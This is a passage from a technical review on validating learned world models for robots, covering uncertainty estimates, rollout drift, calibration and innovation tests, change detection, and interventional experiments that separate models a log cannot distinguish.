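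*MEND* labelled the half of the predictions with the larger errors as wrong. This detector identified them with an AUROC of 0.80 in a simple environment with a wall and 0.69 in a maze, while a simpler density model scored 0.65 and 0.63. Although the detector's overall score was lower in the maze, it was better at finding individual faulty patches of the image there.

The detector can miss a prediction that is plausible but belongs to a different action. If a robot turns left and the model predicts the view after a right turn, the predicted state is reachable, so the detector has no basis for flagging it. *MEND* also tried inferring the action from the predicted change and comparing it with the action taken, but this check scored 0.49, no better than guessing. The world model received the action as input, so even its wrong predictions were usually consistent with that action.

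### Rollouts that drift back to familiar states

Berger and colleagues found that disagreement among networks predicting the next latent state can fall while a rollout gets worse. They trained Dreamer models on four simulated control tasks (swinging up a pole on a cart and making three simple bodies run or hop), with five training runs for each task. They also trained five networks to predict the next latent state and used their disagreement as the uncertainty estimate.

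To measure physical error, they trained another decoder to read the body's position from the latent state. They generated free-running rollouts of 50 steps, replayed the same actions in the simulator from the same start, and compared the predicted and true positions. For each training run, they used the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest.

The physical error grew during the rollout from both familiar and unfamiliar starts. Disagreement stayed low after familiar starts. After unfamiliar starts, it began high but soon fell to the same low level, even though the predicted body was moving further from the true one. With corrected prediction, the error stayed low after familiar starts and shrank after unfamiliar ones.

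Berger and colleagues attribute this to what they call an attractor. When they plotted the latent states in two dimensions, rollouts from unfamiliar starts moved towards regions that the training data covered well. They describe this part of their analysis as qualitative. An ensemble that predicted joint positions and speeds directly did not drift back, and its rollout from an unfamiliar start became unstable.

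The drift can hide an error. Suppose a warehouse robot enters a rarely used aisle, but the rollout gradually turns into a trip down the main aisle. All five networks were trained on thousands of examples from the main aisle, so their predictions agree there. But they agree about the step from one predicted state to the next, and the robot is no longer in any of those states.

Berger and colleagues' choice of starting states may explain some of the fall in disagreement. States picked for extreme values tend to be followed by less extreme ones, whatever the model does. This can't explain the results from the familiar starts. The same effect would make disagreement rise there, but disagreement stayed low as the physical error grew.

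Free-running rollouts also consistently predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator, while predictions corrected by real images were accurate. Familiar states come mostly from the behaviour of a trained agent, which earns high rewards on these tasks, so a rollout that drifts towards them can make a poor plan look both good and reliable.

### How both results can be true

The two studies differ in almost every part of their design:

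| | Hansen and Wang | Berger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One large model for 200 tasks | Smaller Dreamer models, each for one task |
| Signal | Round trip, instability and seed | Disagreement among five networks |
| Error | Difference between images | Difference between body positions |
| Length | Sequences of 24 frames | Rollouts of 50 steps |
| Comparison | Between sequences from many tasks | Between steps of a rollout |

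The last difference may matter most, because a signal can separate hard tasks from easy ones and still fall as the error rises within every rollout. Suppose that on an easy task the signal falls from 2 to 1 as the error rises from 1 to 2, and on a hard task it falls from 9 to 8 as the error rises from 8 to 9. The rank correlation is +0.6 over all four points but −1 within each rollout. Hansen and Wang's correlation therefore doesn't conflict with the falling disagreement that Berger and colleagues observed.

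How well uncertainty reveals error also depends on how error is measured. A predicted image can look almost right even when a small object in it is in the wrong position, and a planner often needs that position. Where the agent goes matters as well. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found that disagreement ranked errors well only near the support of the training data.

In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested an ensemble of five predictors from a published world model that works on a four-legged robot's joint readings. Over rollouts of up to 100 steps, the predictors' disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with their error, and it ranked errors better than a simple count of the steps did. But the disagreement was far too small for the size of the errors. If it had been the right size for normally distributed errors, 68 per cent of errors would have been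 within one standard deviation. Only 16 per cent were within that range at the first step, and 4.6 per cent over 100 steps.

One reason Singh found was that the five predictors shared most of one network. Each had 89 per cent of its parameters in common with the others, so they tended to make the same mistakes. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that replace slow engineering simulations, warns that separately trained networks can also make the same mistakes if they converge on similar solutions. The spread among Singh's fully independent networks was closer to the right size, but still too small.

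The published code also fed the average prediction back to all five predictors at every step, which stopped their differences from building up. When Singh instead fed each predictor its own output, the share of errors within one standard deviation rose from 4.6 to 33 per cent.

Each predictor also gave its own estimate of the noise, but at the first step this was 1,827 times smaller than the error. Singh traced the problem to the training objective, which penalised the squared error of a random draw from the predicted distribution. If the predicted mean is μ, the predicted standard deviation is σ and the true outcome is y, the average penalty is

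(μ − y)² + σ²

This is smallest when σ is zero, no matter how noisy the environment is. Singh's results come from only ten 20-second episodes of one robot with one gait.

Berger and colleagues also measured disagreement one step at a time along a single rollout, so the spread among their networks could not build up either. Separate rollouts might reveal more of the error in their models, as they did for the four-legged robot, but not if every rollout drifted to the same familiar region. Berger and colleagues did not test this, but they call the limitation structural and suspect that it comes from how such latent models learn, and that better uncertainty estimates alone would not solve it.

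Hansen and Wang attribute hallucination mainly to poor data coverage. To support this, they continued training on the same data but sampled every task equally often, so that tasks with long episodes no longer dominated. Image quality, sensitivity to actions and all three signals improved. However, the number of training frames for a task barely predicted whether the model would fail on it, which is a reason for caution about their explanation. Frame counts are a crude measure of coverage, though, since a thousand similar frames may cover very little.

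In the straight-line example, if x ranged from 0 to 2 in the data, the best line would be y = 2x − 2/3, and its error at x = 2 would fall from 2.2 to 0.67. More data would not reduce that error further, and lines fitted to 10,000 points would still differ by only about 0.007. Better coverage can therefore remove much of an error and still leave disagreement a poor guide to the rest.

Neither study ran the experiment that could help settle the dispute for latent world models. Researchers could train the models from *Biased Dreams* on much broader data and check whether disagreement rises with physical error over 50 steps. If it did, that would favour the coverage explanation. If rollouts still drifted to familiar states while the error grew, the model's design would be the more likely cause.

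## How should predictions be compared with real observations?

A grounding check compares the model's predictions with what then happened in the environment. It needs real outcomes, so it takes more effort than an internal check, but it can expose an error that every part of the model shares. A careless comparison can still give a poor model a good score.

### The basic procedure

An engineer who wants to check the model that her warehouse robot plans with could proceed as follows:

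1. Before each test run, store the model's prediction and the spread it gives around that prediction.
2. Predict as many steps ahead as the planner looks, with no observations after the start.
3. When the outcome arrives, score the prediction against it.
4. Score a naive forecast, such as "nothing changes", on the same data.
5. Estimate how much error a perfect model would still make because of noise, and judge the score against that too.

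Storing predictions in advance keeps the outcome from influencing them. The engineer should also store the actions that the robot really took. Otherwise she can't tell a wrong prediction about the world from a wrong guess about the robot's next move. Timing errors are easy to make. Singh (2026) found in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* that the published evaluation code for a four-legged robot's world model supplied each joint command one step late. The data file also joined ten episodes without marking the boundaries, so 352 of the 9,961 windows that the code cut from it ran from the end of one episode into the start of the next.

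Comparing a model with the naive forecast, which repeats the last observation, can reveal that a seemingly good score is poor. Suppose the robot moves at half a metre per second and the model predicts its position 20 times a second. An average error of 3 centimetres seems small in a large building, but the robot moves only 2.5 centimetres between predictions, so repeating its last position would be more accurate.

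Maheshwari (2026), in *Prediction or Persistence?*, compared the accuracy of video models with and without their predictors. In each of 27,000 trials, a model had to pick the true continuation of a household video from eleven clips of the same video, so guessing would be right 9 per cent of the time. One version of V-JEPA 2, which predicts future latent states, was right 43.7 per cent of the time. When Maheshwari bypassed its predictor and had it pick the clip most similar to what had just happened, it was still right 39.6 per cent of the time. The predictor therefore added only about 4 percentage points, compared with 29 percentage points in the newer V-JEPA 2.1. For clips one second long, a smaller version of V-JEPA 2 did worse with its predictor (45.2 per cent) than without it (50.0 per cent). These results help interpret prediction scores, but they don't show how well the models would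 plan, because the videos contained no robot actions.

Noise also limits how low the error can go. The commuter's last traffic light is red on 40 per cent of mornings, so a forecast of 0.4 has an average squared error of 0.24, and no forecast based on the same information can do better. If the engineer can repeat a test from the same starting state, she can estimate this limit from how much the outcomes vary.

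### Why one-step scores can look good while rollouts fail

Suppose the robot drifts 1 centimetre left at each step and its model omits this drift. Bumps in the floor also move the robot at random, with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres per step. The table compares the typical (root-mean-square) error of free-running predictions from this model and from a perfect one.

| Steps ahead | Perfect model | Model without the drift | Ratio |
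|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 cm | 5.1 cm | 1.02 |
| 25 | 25 cm | 35 cm | 1.4 |
| 100 | 50 cm | 112 cm | 2.2 |
| 400 | 100 cm | 412 cm | 4.1 |

With corrected prediction, the score would stay at 5.1 centimetres however long the test ran, because each new observation removes the accumulated drift. *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (2026) explains that a latent model's error likewise stays at its one-step level at every horizon if the tester supplies the true latent state at every step. The table also shows that even a perfect model's free-running error grows, because each step adds noise. Growth alone therefore doesn't show that a model is faulty, and the engineer needs the perfect model's column for comparison.

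The same thing happens with predictions that are either right or wrong. *ROTE* (2026), a benchmark of memorised sequences, states that the probability of a fully correct rollout is the product of the probabilities of getting each step right, given that all earlier steps were right. If that probability is 99 per cent at every step, a 100-step rollout is fully correct only 37 per cent of the time.

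Singh compared two versions of the robot's model, one trained on single steps and the other on its own eight-step rollouts, holding out each of the ten recorded episodes in turn. The single-step version was more accurate one step ahead, but the rollout version was more accurate over 368 steps, or 7.4 seconds, on all ten episodes. Over 100 steps, the single-step version's error was 2.6 times as large as the rollout version's.

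One-step scores were also a bad guide to compressing the model. With 30 per cent of its weights removed, the model kept 90 per cent of its one-step advantage over a forecast that nothing changes, but only 39 per cent of its 100-step advantage.

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) found a similar reversal in planning. Of three trained versions of a latent world model, the two with the lowest one-step errors did worse than random actions when used for planning on the longer task. The versions also received different amounts of history, so accuracy may not explain the result.

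### Are the errors as large as the model predicted?

One-step errors still contain useful evidence in their direction, their size relative to the predicted spread, and their order in time. The starting point is surprise. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, give the standard definition, −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the model gave to the observed outcome y. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this is

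surprise = ½z² + log σ + constant, where z = (y − μ)/σ

The quantity z is the standardised residual, the error measured in units of the predicted spread.

Predictions should be checked by whether outcomes are more surprising than the model predicts they will be, because high surprise alone does not show that a model is wrong. Wang and colleagues give the example of a dartboard on which every spot is equally likely to be hit. Each throw lands somewhere very improbable, even though the thrower's model of the board is perfect.

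If the model is right and the noise is normal, z has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A mean away from 0 indicates bias. In the drift example, z averages 0.2 over 400 steps. The standard error of that average is 0.05, so the average is four standard errors from zero. The typical one-step error rose by only 2 per cent, because squaring the errors discards their direction.

A related check counts how often outcomes fall inside the predicted intervals. A model is calibrated if its 90 per cent intervals contain 90 per cent of outcomes, its 50 per cent intervals contain 50 per cent, and so on. With 100 independent outcomes, a count of 84 to 96 inside the 90 per cent intervals is consistent with calibration. The ensemble in Singh's earlier test clearly fails this check because its predicted spread was far too small.

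These calculations require independent outcomes, and overlapping stretches of one recording are not independent. Each of Singh's 20-second episodes yields only two non-overlapping tests of 368 steps. With four such tests, one of two equally good models would win all four by luck one time in eight, so Singh does not treat any comparison of that size as settled.

Calibration can also hide an error that shows up in the order of the residuals. The slipping warehouse robot's model is calibrated, and because it always gives a slip a 50 per cent chance, every outcome has the surprise log 2, exactly as the model predicts. But the slips come ten in a row on wet days and never on dry ones. To detect this, the engineer can compute the correlation between each residual and the next:

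r = Σ zₜzₜ₊₁ / Σ zₜ²

where both sums run over the same pairs of successive steps. For n independent pairs, r should lie within about 2/√n of zero. Twenty crossings give 180 pairs and a limit of 0.15, but the slipping robot's r is 1. Residuals without such correlations are called white.

This test suits one-step predictions. Two 16-step forecasts that start one step apart share 15 steps of noise, so their errors are correlated even if the model is perfect.

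Dividing the error by the predicted spread can hide mistakes, because a model that predicts a wide spread wherever it is wrong will have small standardised residuals. The robot monitor in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) divides by the spread to give less weight to errors where the model is uncertain, then compares the average over a window with reference runs. On a simulated pushing task in *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026), the plain error was slightly better at separating recorded movements from artificially altered ones, with an AUROC of 0.982 against 0.972 for an error scaled by spread. Engineers therefore have reason to record both the plain and the scaled error.

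### The innovation test

Control engineers have a test that combines the errors in several measured quantities. It comes from the Kalman filter, an algorithm that tracks a moving system by predicting its next measurement and then correcting the prediction. The innovation ν is the difference between the actual measurement and the predicted one. If S is the covariance matrix that the filter predicts for ν, the normalised innovation squared is

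ε = νᵀS⁻¹ν

For three quantities with uncorrelated errors, this is z₁² + z₂² + z₃², which averages 3. The matrix S⁻¹ accounts for correlated errors, such as those in a robot's speed and position. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) points out that the test needs only measurements, whereas a similar test of the filter's estimated state needs the true state.

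If the model is right and the noise is normal, ε follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each measured quantity. Innovations at different times are also independent, so the engineer can add up the values of ε. For three quantities measured over 50 steps, the sum has 150 degrees of freedom, averages 150 and lies between about 118 and 186 in 95 per cent of tests.

Suppose the real errors have 1.5 times the variance that the model predicts. The sum then averages

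1.5 × 150 = 225

and exceeds 186 in about 94 per cent of tests. A test of only 10 steps would have an upper limit of 47 and an average sum of 45, so it would catch the same fault only about 40 per cent of the time.

A sum above the range means that the predicted spread is too small or that the predictions are biased. *Weak in the NEES?* (2018) explains that a sum below the range means that the predicted spread is too large. A bias and an overly large predicted spread can cancel each other out in the sum. If the real noise has 75 per cent of the predicted variance and a bias supplies the other 25 per cent, the sum still averages 150. Checking the mean of the residuals would reveal the bias, because over 50 steps it is about four standard errors from zero in each quantity.

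The order of the innovations can reveal what the model left out. *Optimal state estimation for cavity optomechanical systems* (2015) reports an experiment in which the normalised innovations had a mean close to zero, but their frequency spectrum had two features outside the 95 per cent range for white noise. Both were due to effects that the filter's model omitted.

Many tracking systems discard measurements that look like outliers. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows that the usual limits do not apply to the measurements that remain. Suppose a filter rejects any measurement with ε above 7.8, which should remove 5 per cent of them. If the real variance is 1.5 times the predicted one, the sum of ε over 50 accepted measurements averages only about 163, well inside the usual range. The fault is visible in the rejection rate, which rises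 from 5 to 16 per cent.

### A running test for change

A robot at work needs to notice when its model stops being right. Checking each error separately misses small lasting changes, and averaging over a long window reacts slowly. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence for a change and resets whenever the total falls below zero:

g ← max(0, g + log[p₁(y)/p₀(y)])

Here p₀ is the model's prediction and p₁ is the prediction if the change has happened. The test raises an alarm when g passes a threshold h.

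For three quantities whose error variance rises by half, each step adds ε/6 − 0.61. That averages −0.11 before the change and +0.14 after it, so the total stays near zero and then climbs. The average time to a false alarm is at least eʰ steps, while the delay after a real change is roughly h/0.14 steps. For a robot that takes 20 steps per second, this gives:

| Threshold h | Average time to a false alarm, at least | Approximate delay |
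|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 seconds | 1.8 seconds |
| 10 | 18 minutes | 3.5 seconds |
| 14.4 | 1 day | 5 seconds |

Allowing a longer delay before raising an alarm makes false alarms much less frequent. Smaller changes take longer to detect, and five seconds may be too long if the robot is about to hit something.

The engineer rarely knows p₁ in advance. In *How Uncertain Is My Action?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a test that searches over the size of the change and the time it began. The errors of their learned models were not white noise even without a fault, so they set the thresholds from fault-free runs instead of the theoretical distribution. They also prove that if the model's errors vary from one session to the next, no amount of data from a single session can reveal a fault smaller than that variation. Comparing with fault-free runs from the same session removes this limit.

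### Faults that prediction error has caught

*World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2025) applied this comparison to trained Dreamer agents. At every step, the world model predicted the next 16 observations and rewards, using the actions the policy would choose along the way. After those 16 steps, the researchers averaged the absolute differences between the predictions and the actual observations and rewards.

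The researchers then changed the environment without warning. When they raised gravity by 50 per cent, a simulated walker kept falling, and the observation error rose with each fall. A simulated arm was holding a ball at a target when they tripled the gear ratio of its elbow. The error rose from about 0.4 to 1.0, mostly because of the elbow's rotation and the ball rattling in the gripper. For a simulated quadcopter, a sudden push raised the error from below 0.25 to above 0.5. They also hit a real 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick in flight. The error was higher and more variable throughout the real flight, but the blow still produced a clear peak. The method also worked on images, where the error showed where on the screen a lunar lander had left its expected path.

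The arm experiment also shows why a fixed threshold is hard to set. The error had already reached about 1.5 while the arm was picking up the ball normally. A threshold low enough to catch the elbow fault would have raised a false alarm during the pick-up, so the threshold would have to depend on the phase of the task.

Domberg and Schildbach report that they could not distinguish some of their changes from noise using the average error, although the errors in individual variables often revealed these changes. They also warn against treating the error as a measure of danger. A car can easily correct for moving slightly further forward than predicted, but the same error sideways may put it off the road. Deciding which errors matter requires knowledge of the task.

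Domberg and Schildbach's follow-up, *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), shows how averaging can hide a fault. They used an alarm to start retraining whenever the observation or reward error moved more than three standard deviations from its recent average. The alarm detected weakened leg motors in a simulated four-legged robot and a model car's move from simulation to a real track. But when they put socks on the car's rear wheels, its reward fell by about 20 per cent and the error in its turning rate peaked, while the average observation error barely moved. If 20 variables usually have equal errors and one error grows to five times its usual size, the average rises by only 20 per cent. An alarm based on the recent average may also miss slow wear, because the average shifts as the robot wears.

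Li and colleagues show that a fault can even lower the model's surprise, because if a motor moves the arm less than commanded, the scene changes less and may be easier to predict. They therefore use the model to calculate how each kind of actuator fault would shift its predictions, and look only for errors in those directions. For the weakest faults in simulation, the total surprise had an AUROC of 0.44 to 0.60, close to guessing, and their method scored up to 0.38 higher. On a real arm, they introduced a 10-degree offset in the base joint that the joint sensors did not register. The method estimated the offset at 10.1 degrees from the wrist camera, and correcting for it cut the typical reaching error from about 37 millimetres to between 3 and 5.5. The method can identify only the types of fault the researchers listed beforehand.

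### Which quantities to compare

Many world models predict latent states or images rather than positions and speeds, and for these the size of an error can be misleading.

Latent errors can be small because the encoder discards the part of the observation that the model failed to predict. Suppose the model predicts an empty aisle and the camera then shows a low pallet. If the encoder leaves out the pallet, the observed latent state is the same as the predicted one, and the error is zero. Latent errors also have no fixed unit. Halving every number in the latent state cuts the squared error to a quarter without improving any prediction, so these errors are not comparable between models, as *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) notes.

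Latent prediction errors may not track how predictable a scene is. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) tested V-JEPA 2 on 192 videos of physical events. On average, the error was higher for versions that repeated a single frame than for the originals, although a still video should be the easiest kind to predict. In a separate test, darkening the picture or shifting its colours lowered the error. The encoder processed all the frames together before the model predicted some of them, so these results may not carry over to models that see only the past.

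Pixel errors, by contrast, can be large over things that don't matter. Suppose a model omits a cup that fills 1 per cent of an image, causing an error of 100 brightness levels on those pixels. The average error over the image is 1 level. If the model instead fails to predict that a lamp will dim the whole scene by 5 levels, the average error is five times as large, though the robot's task is unaffected. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) describes video models that score well on full frames by preserving the background while the object the robot is handling dissolves. The paper therefore also scores the pixels of the object and of the robot separately.

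Positions, contacts and task success are usually better quantities to compare, because they have fixed units and the planner's choices depend on them. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* trains a decoder to convert the latent state into physical units, then freezes the decoder. This makes models comparable, but a decoder cannot recover an object, such as a pallet, that the encoder left out of the latent state. Outcomes that safety depends on should be measured independently of the model, for example with a ceiling camera or a bumper switch. A faulty sensor can then also cause a mismatch between prediction and observation.

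### Predicted and realised return

The most direct test for model exploitation is to carry out the plans the planner chose. Yu and colleagues define the exploitability gap as

gap = Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)

where π̂ is the policy that an optimiser produced using the model, Ĵ(π̂) is its predicted return and J(π̂) is the return it really earns. A large positive gap means that the optimiser found behaviour that works in the model but not in the environment.

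The gap between an agent's score in the learned model and its score in the real environment can be a clear sign that the model is wrong. In Ha and Schmidhuber's fireball game, the score in the model was 1,893 points higher than the real score at the lowest temperature setting and 174 points lower at the setting that worked best. Yet Yu and colleagues found essentially no reports of this gap in roughly forty recent works on world models for control, evaluation and synthetic data.

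The test must use policies that were optimised using the model. Planning favours plans for which the model's predictions are too optimistic, so a test on random plans could show no gap between predicted and real results.

Measuring the gap between predicted and real success rates precisely takes many real trials. If the model predicts 90 per cent success and the robot succeeds in 14 of 20 trials, the gap is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Running 80 trials would halve the margin. Where 80 trials are too many, Yu and colleagues suggest at least reporting whether the plans that score highest in the model succeed when the robot carries them out.

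Prediction scores can't replace this test. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the published model on data from a physics simulator, and all 18 predicted better than the original both one and eight steps ahead. The original model had produced policies that walked, but policies trained inside 13 of the copies failed in the simulator, typically by falling or standing still.

A gap of zero doesn't show that the agent has found the best plan. The agent that wrongly treats an open gate as shut and the seller with the wrong demand line both earn, on average, exactly what their models predict. The gap can reveal options the model overrates, but not those it underrates.

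### What watching can never find

More data makes all these tests more sensitive, but only to errors that affect the outcomes the agent observes. As long as the balancing robot's controller keeps using the same rule, the rival model with the weaker motor is observationally equivalent to the true dynamics and gives the same residuals. Under the rival model, the innovation sum therefore stays in its normal range, successive residuals are uncorrelated, and the CUSUM test raises only false alarms.

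The model fitted to the delivery robot's log from the wet yard would also pass, even though it is wrong about what slowing down does. Its predictions are calibrated at both speeds as long as the operator keeps driving as she does, and its errors show no pattern over time if wet and dry days come at random.

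## Why does setting the action expose errors that watching misses?

The balancing robot's rival model and the model of the wet yard both pass every test that relies on ordinary experience. The usual policy ties the action to the situation, so their effects cannot be separated in the log. An interventional test breaks that tie by setting the action independently of the usual policy, for instance by tossing a coin, and comparing the outcome with the model's prediction.

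### Seeing an action and setting it

Smoke is evidence of fire, but running a smoke machine does not start a fire. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, uses this example to distinguish observation from intervention. In the notation of causal inference, p(fire | smoke) is the probability of fire when someone sees smoke, and p(fire | do(smoke)) is the probability of fire when someone makes smoke.

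Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, give the rule for calculating the second kind of probability. First write the joint probability of all the variables as a product, with one factor for each variable given its direct causes. Setting a variable removes its own factor and leaves the others alone. For the delivery robot in the yard, the product is

p(ground) × p(speed | ground) × p(skid | ground, speed)

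The middle factor describes the operator's habit of slowing down on wet days. If a coin sets the speed, that habit no longer matters. The ground is still wet on half of all days, so

p(skid | do(slow)) = 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%

In the operator's log every slow trip took place on a wet day, which is why p(skid | slow) is 20 per cent.

| Speed | Skids when the operator chose the speed | Skids when a coin chose it |
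|---|---|---|
| Slow | 20% | 11% |
| Fast | 2% | 15% |

Setting the speed by coin flip reverses the ranking of the two speeds. This works even if nobody knows the ground matters, because wet days fall into both groups equally often on average. It also adds the fast trips on wet days and slow trips on dry days that the log lacked.

The error about fast driving shows up quickly. In 20 fast trips set by the coin, the robot skids three times on average. If the model's 2 per cent were right, the chance of three or more skids would be only 0.7 per cent. The error about slow driving takes more trips to detect. In 100 slow trips, the model predicts 20 skids, give or take 4, but the true average is 11.

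The coin flip has to set the speed, though. If the operator overrules it whenever the ground looks wet, speed depends on the ground again. The engineer can still group the trips by coin result rather than by actual speed, which keeps the groups comparable but makes the difference between them smaller.

### A test that separates the balancing robot's two models

The true lean of the balancing robot follows x′ = 1.2x + u + noise, and the rival model predicts x′ = 0.85x + 0.5u. Because the controller always sets the push to u = −0.7x, both come to 0.5x. Now let the engineer add a small random amount d to each push, drawn without regard to the lean:

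u = −0.7x + d

The two models then part:

truth: x′ = 0.5x + d + noise

rival's prediction: 0.5x + 0.5d

rival's residual: 0.5d + noise

If the rival were right, its residuals would have no relation to d. Suppose that d and the noise both have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the test lasts 64 steps. When the engineer fits a line to the residuals against d, the slope averages 0.5, with a standard error of

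0.1 / (0.1 × √64) = 0.125

The slope is four standard errors from zero. A correct model would produce a slope that far out about once in 16,000 tests.

Someone who looked only at the size of the errors would probably miss the fault in the same data. The variance of the residuals rises by 25 per cent, from 0.01 to 0.0125, but a variance estimate from 64 steps is uncertain by about 18 per cent, so the rise is only 1.4 standard errors. Reaching four standard errors this way would take 512 steps. The regression needs far fewer because the engineer knows d and can look for the part of the error that varies with it.

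We can also use the slope to repair the model. Adding it to the rival's motor strength of 0.5 gives the true strength, b = 1.0. From the log, a − 0.7b = 0.5, so the other coefficient, a, must be 1.2.

Without d, the rival's residual is pure noise whether it is computed over 64 steps or 64 million. More generally, *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019) states that identification is impossible under a constant feedback rule with no outside disturbance. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) proves, for a standard class of linear models, that adding a sufficiently varied signal makes the system identifiable whatever the controller. Without such a signal, the controller has to be complex enough, or delayed enough, relative to the system for the system to be identifiable.

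Prior knowledge can sometimes replace the added signal. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) points out that identifiability under feedback depends partly on what the engineer already knows about the system and its controller. If she had already measured the motor's strength on a workbench, she could have estimated the other coefficient from the ordinary log.

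Adding variation makes the robot balance less well. In this example, its typical lean rises by about 40 per cent, from 0.115 to 0.163. Halving d would limit the rise to 12 per cent, but the test would then need 256 steps to be as convincing. In *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025), a robot whose controller steers it to a fixed point also strayed further from its path when the added signal was five times as strong.

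### How to design the test

Before the test begins, the engineer should fix the prediction, the quantity to measure, the number of steps ahead, the range of actions and the threshold for failure. If she instead measures 20 unrelated quantities, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, and reports the worst, she will find fault with a perfect model 64 per cent of the time.

She can choose the actions at random, as in the yard, or run different actions from the same starting state, which removes differences between runs that have nothing to do with the action. Resetting to the same state is easy in a simulator but only approximate with a physical robot, so there it helps to randomise which action comes first. Yu and colleagues argue that if hidden influences may have affected a log, researchers have to measure interventional error by resetting the state and executing actions, because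 they can't measure it from the log alone.

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* describes a version of this test for models that predict latent states. The tester runs the same action sequence in the environment and in the model, beginning from the same real starting state. A decoder, trained on real states and then frozen, reads the quantity of interest from the final latent state. Before scoring the model, the tester checks that the decoder can read the quantity from real starting states and can detect the action's real effect from the real outcome. If the decoder fails either check, the tester stops, because a bad score might be the decoder's fault.

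We can interpret a model's score by comparing it with the error of predicting that the action has no effect and with the decoder's own error. Suppose a push moves a box 10 centimetres. Predicting no effect is wrong by 10 centimetres. A model that predicts 25 centimetres in the right direction is wrong by 15, so it does worse than predicting no effect. If the decoder misreads the box's real final position by 3 centimetres, a model with an error of 4 is close to the best result possible with that decoder.

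The study also avoids counting the same evidence twice. In one experiment, each of 96 groups of runs supplied three starting states and six contrasts between actions but counted as a single independent result. Before applying the procedure to trained models, the study ran it on ten artificial cases with known answers. One purpose was to confirm that the procedure could distinguish a model that lacks the information from one that has it but wrongly predicts how it changes.

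The test actions should cover the range the planner considers. The warehouse robot's straight-line model of stopping distance, fitted at 1 metre per second, would pass any test close to that speed and still give a planner the wrong stopping distance at 2 metres per second. One way to cover the range is to record every action the planner evaluates during its searches and draw the test actions from that record. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* reports separate results for actions typical of a trained policy and for random actions, because a model can handle one kind well and the other badly.

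### Where to spend the trials

Real trials are slow, so it matters which ones the engineer runs. A trial can separate two models only if they predict different outcomes for it. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, and the predictions differ by g, one trial adds on average

g² / 2σ²

to the log of the odds in favour of the correct model. The balancing robot shows how widely trials differ:

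| Trial (one step) | Difference g | Average evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Usual rule, any lean | 0 | 0 |
| Usual rule plus a typical d of 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| Motor off at a lean of 1 | 0.35 | 6.1 |

Tilting the robot to a lean of 1 and cutting the motor for one step gives as much evidence as 49 steps of random variation, and typically multiplies the odds by about 460. The engineer can find such trials without knowing the true dynamics by fitting several models that all match the log and looking for the actions on which their predictions differ most.

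Looking for disagreement between her models can't reveal errors that they all share. She should therefore use some trials to test the plans that the planner ranks highest, because planning favours plans that the model overrates. She should also keep a few trials for options that both the models and the planner rule out, such as the gate that the maze agent wrongly treats as shut, because neither disagreement nor the planner's rankings would lead her to test them.

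High surprise is a poor guide to where to test. Wang and colleagues contrast the usual measure of surprise, −log p(y), with Bayesian surprise, the divergence between an observer's beliefs after an observation and her beliefs before it. The average Bayesian surprise over a trial's possible outcomes is the information the trial is expected to provide.

The two measures can rank trials in opposite orders, so an agent that seeks out surprise may choose the less informative trial. The commuter's last traffic light is red on 40 per cent of mornings, and she has seen it so often that another morning teaches her nothing about that rate. Its average surprise is still 0.67, in natural-log units. Trying a gate that she thinks has a 5 per cent chance of being open has an average surprise of only 0.20, but all of that is information, because one attempt settles whether the gate is open.

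Wang and colleagues warn that Bayesian surprise may overlook a rare but important anomaly, because each new observation changes the belief less as evidence accumulates. They describe a corrected measure that compares the current belief with the belief that a learner with no experience would form from the new observation alone. Expected information also depends on the agent's starting probabilities, so an agent that gives the gate no chance of being open expects to learn nothing by trying it.

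### What a trial is worth

Information about the gate is useful only if the agent will make enough trips to benefit from it. Let p be the chance that the gate is open, s the steps saved on each trip if it is, c the extra steps that a failed attempt costs, and N the number of trips left, including this one. If the gate stays as the agent finds it, and a step next month matters as much as a step now, trying it pays when

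p × s × N > (1 − p) × c

In the maze, an open gate would save 6 steps per trip, and a failed attempt adds 11. At p = 5 per cent, trying the gate is worthwhile on average if at least 35 trips remain, counting the current one. At 1 per cent, at least 182 must remain. The threshold also depends on the layout. If a failed attempt added 8 steps and the open route saved 8, then at 5 per cent the agent would break even with 19 trips remaining and gain with more.

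The value of p can't come from the model under test, because that model represents the gate as shut. An engineer might estimate it from maintenance records, or from how often the agent's other old beliefs about gates have turned out to be false. Dyna-Q+ doesn't need p because it gives a bonus to actions the agent hasn't tried recently, but it retries the gate at the same interval regardless of how many trips the agent has left.

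### How many trials are enough

Suppose a robot completes 300 test crossings without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of such a clean record would be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

so a rate much above 1 per cent is unlikely. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure put the rate below 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 crossings therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials.

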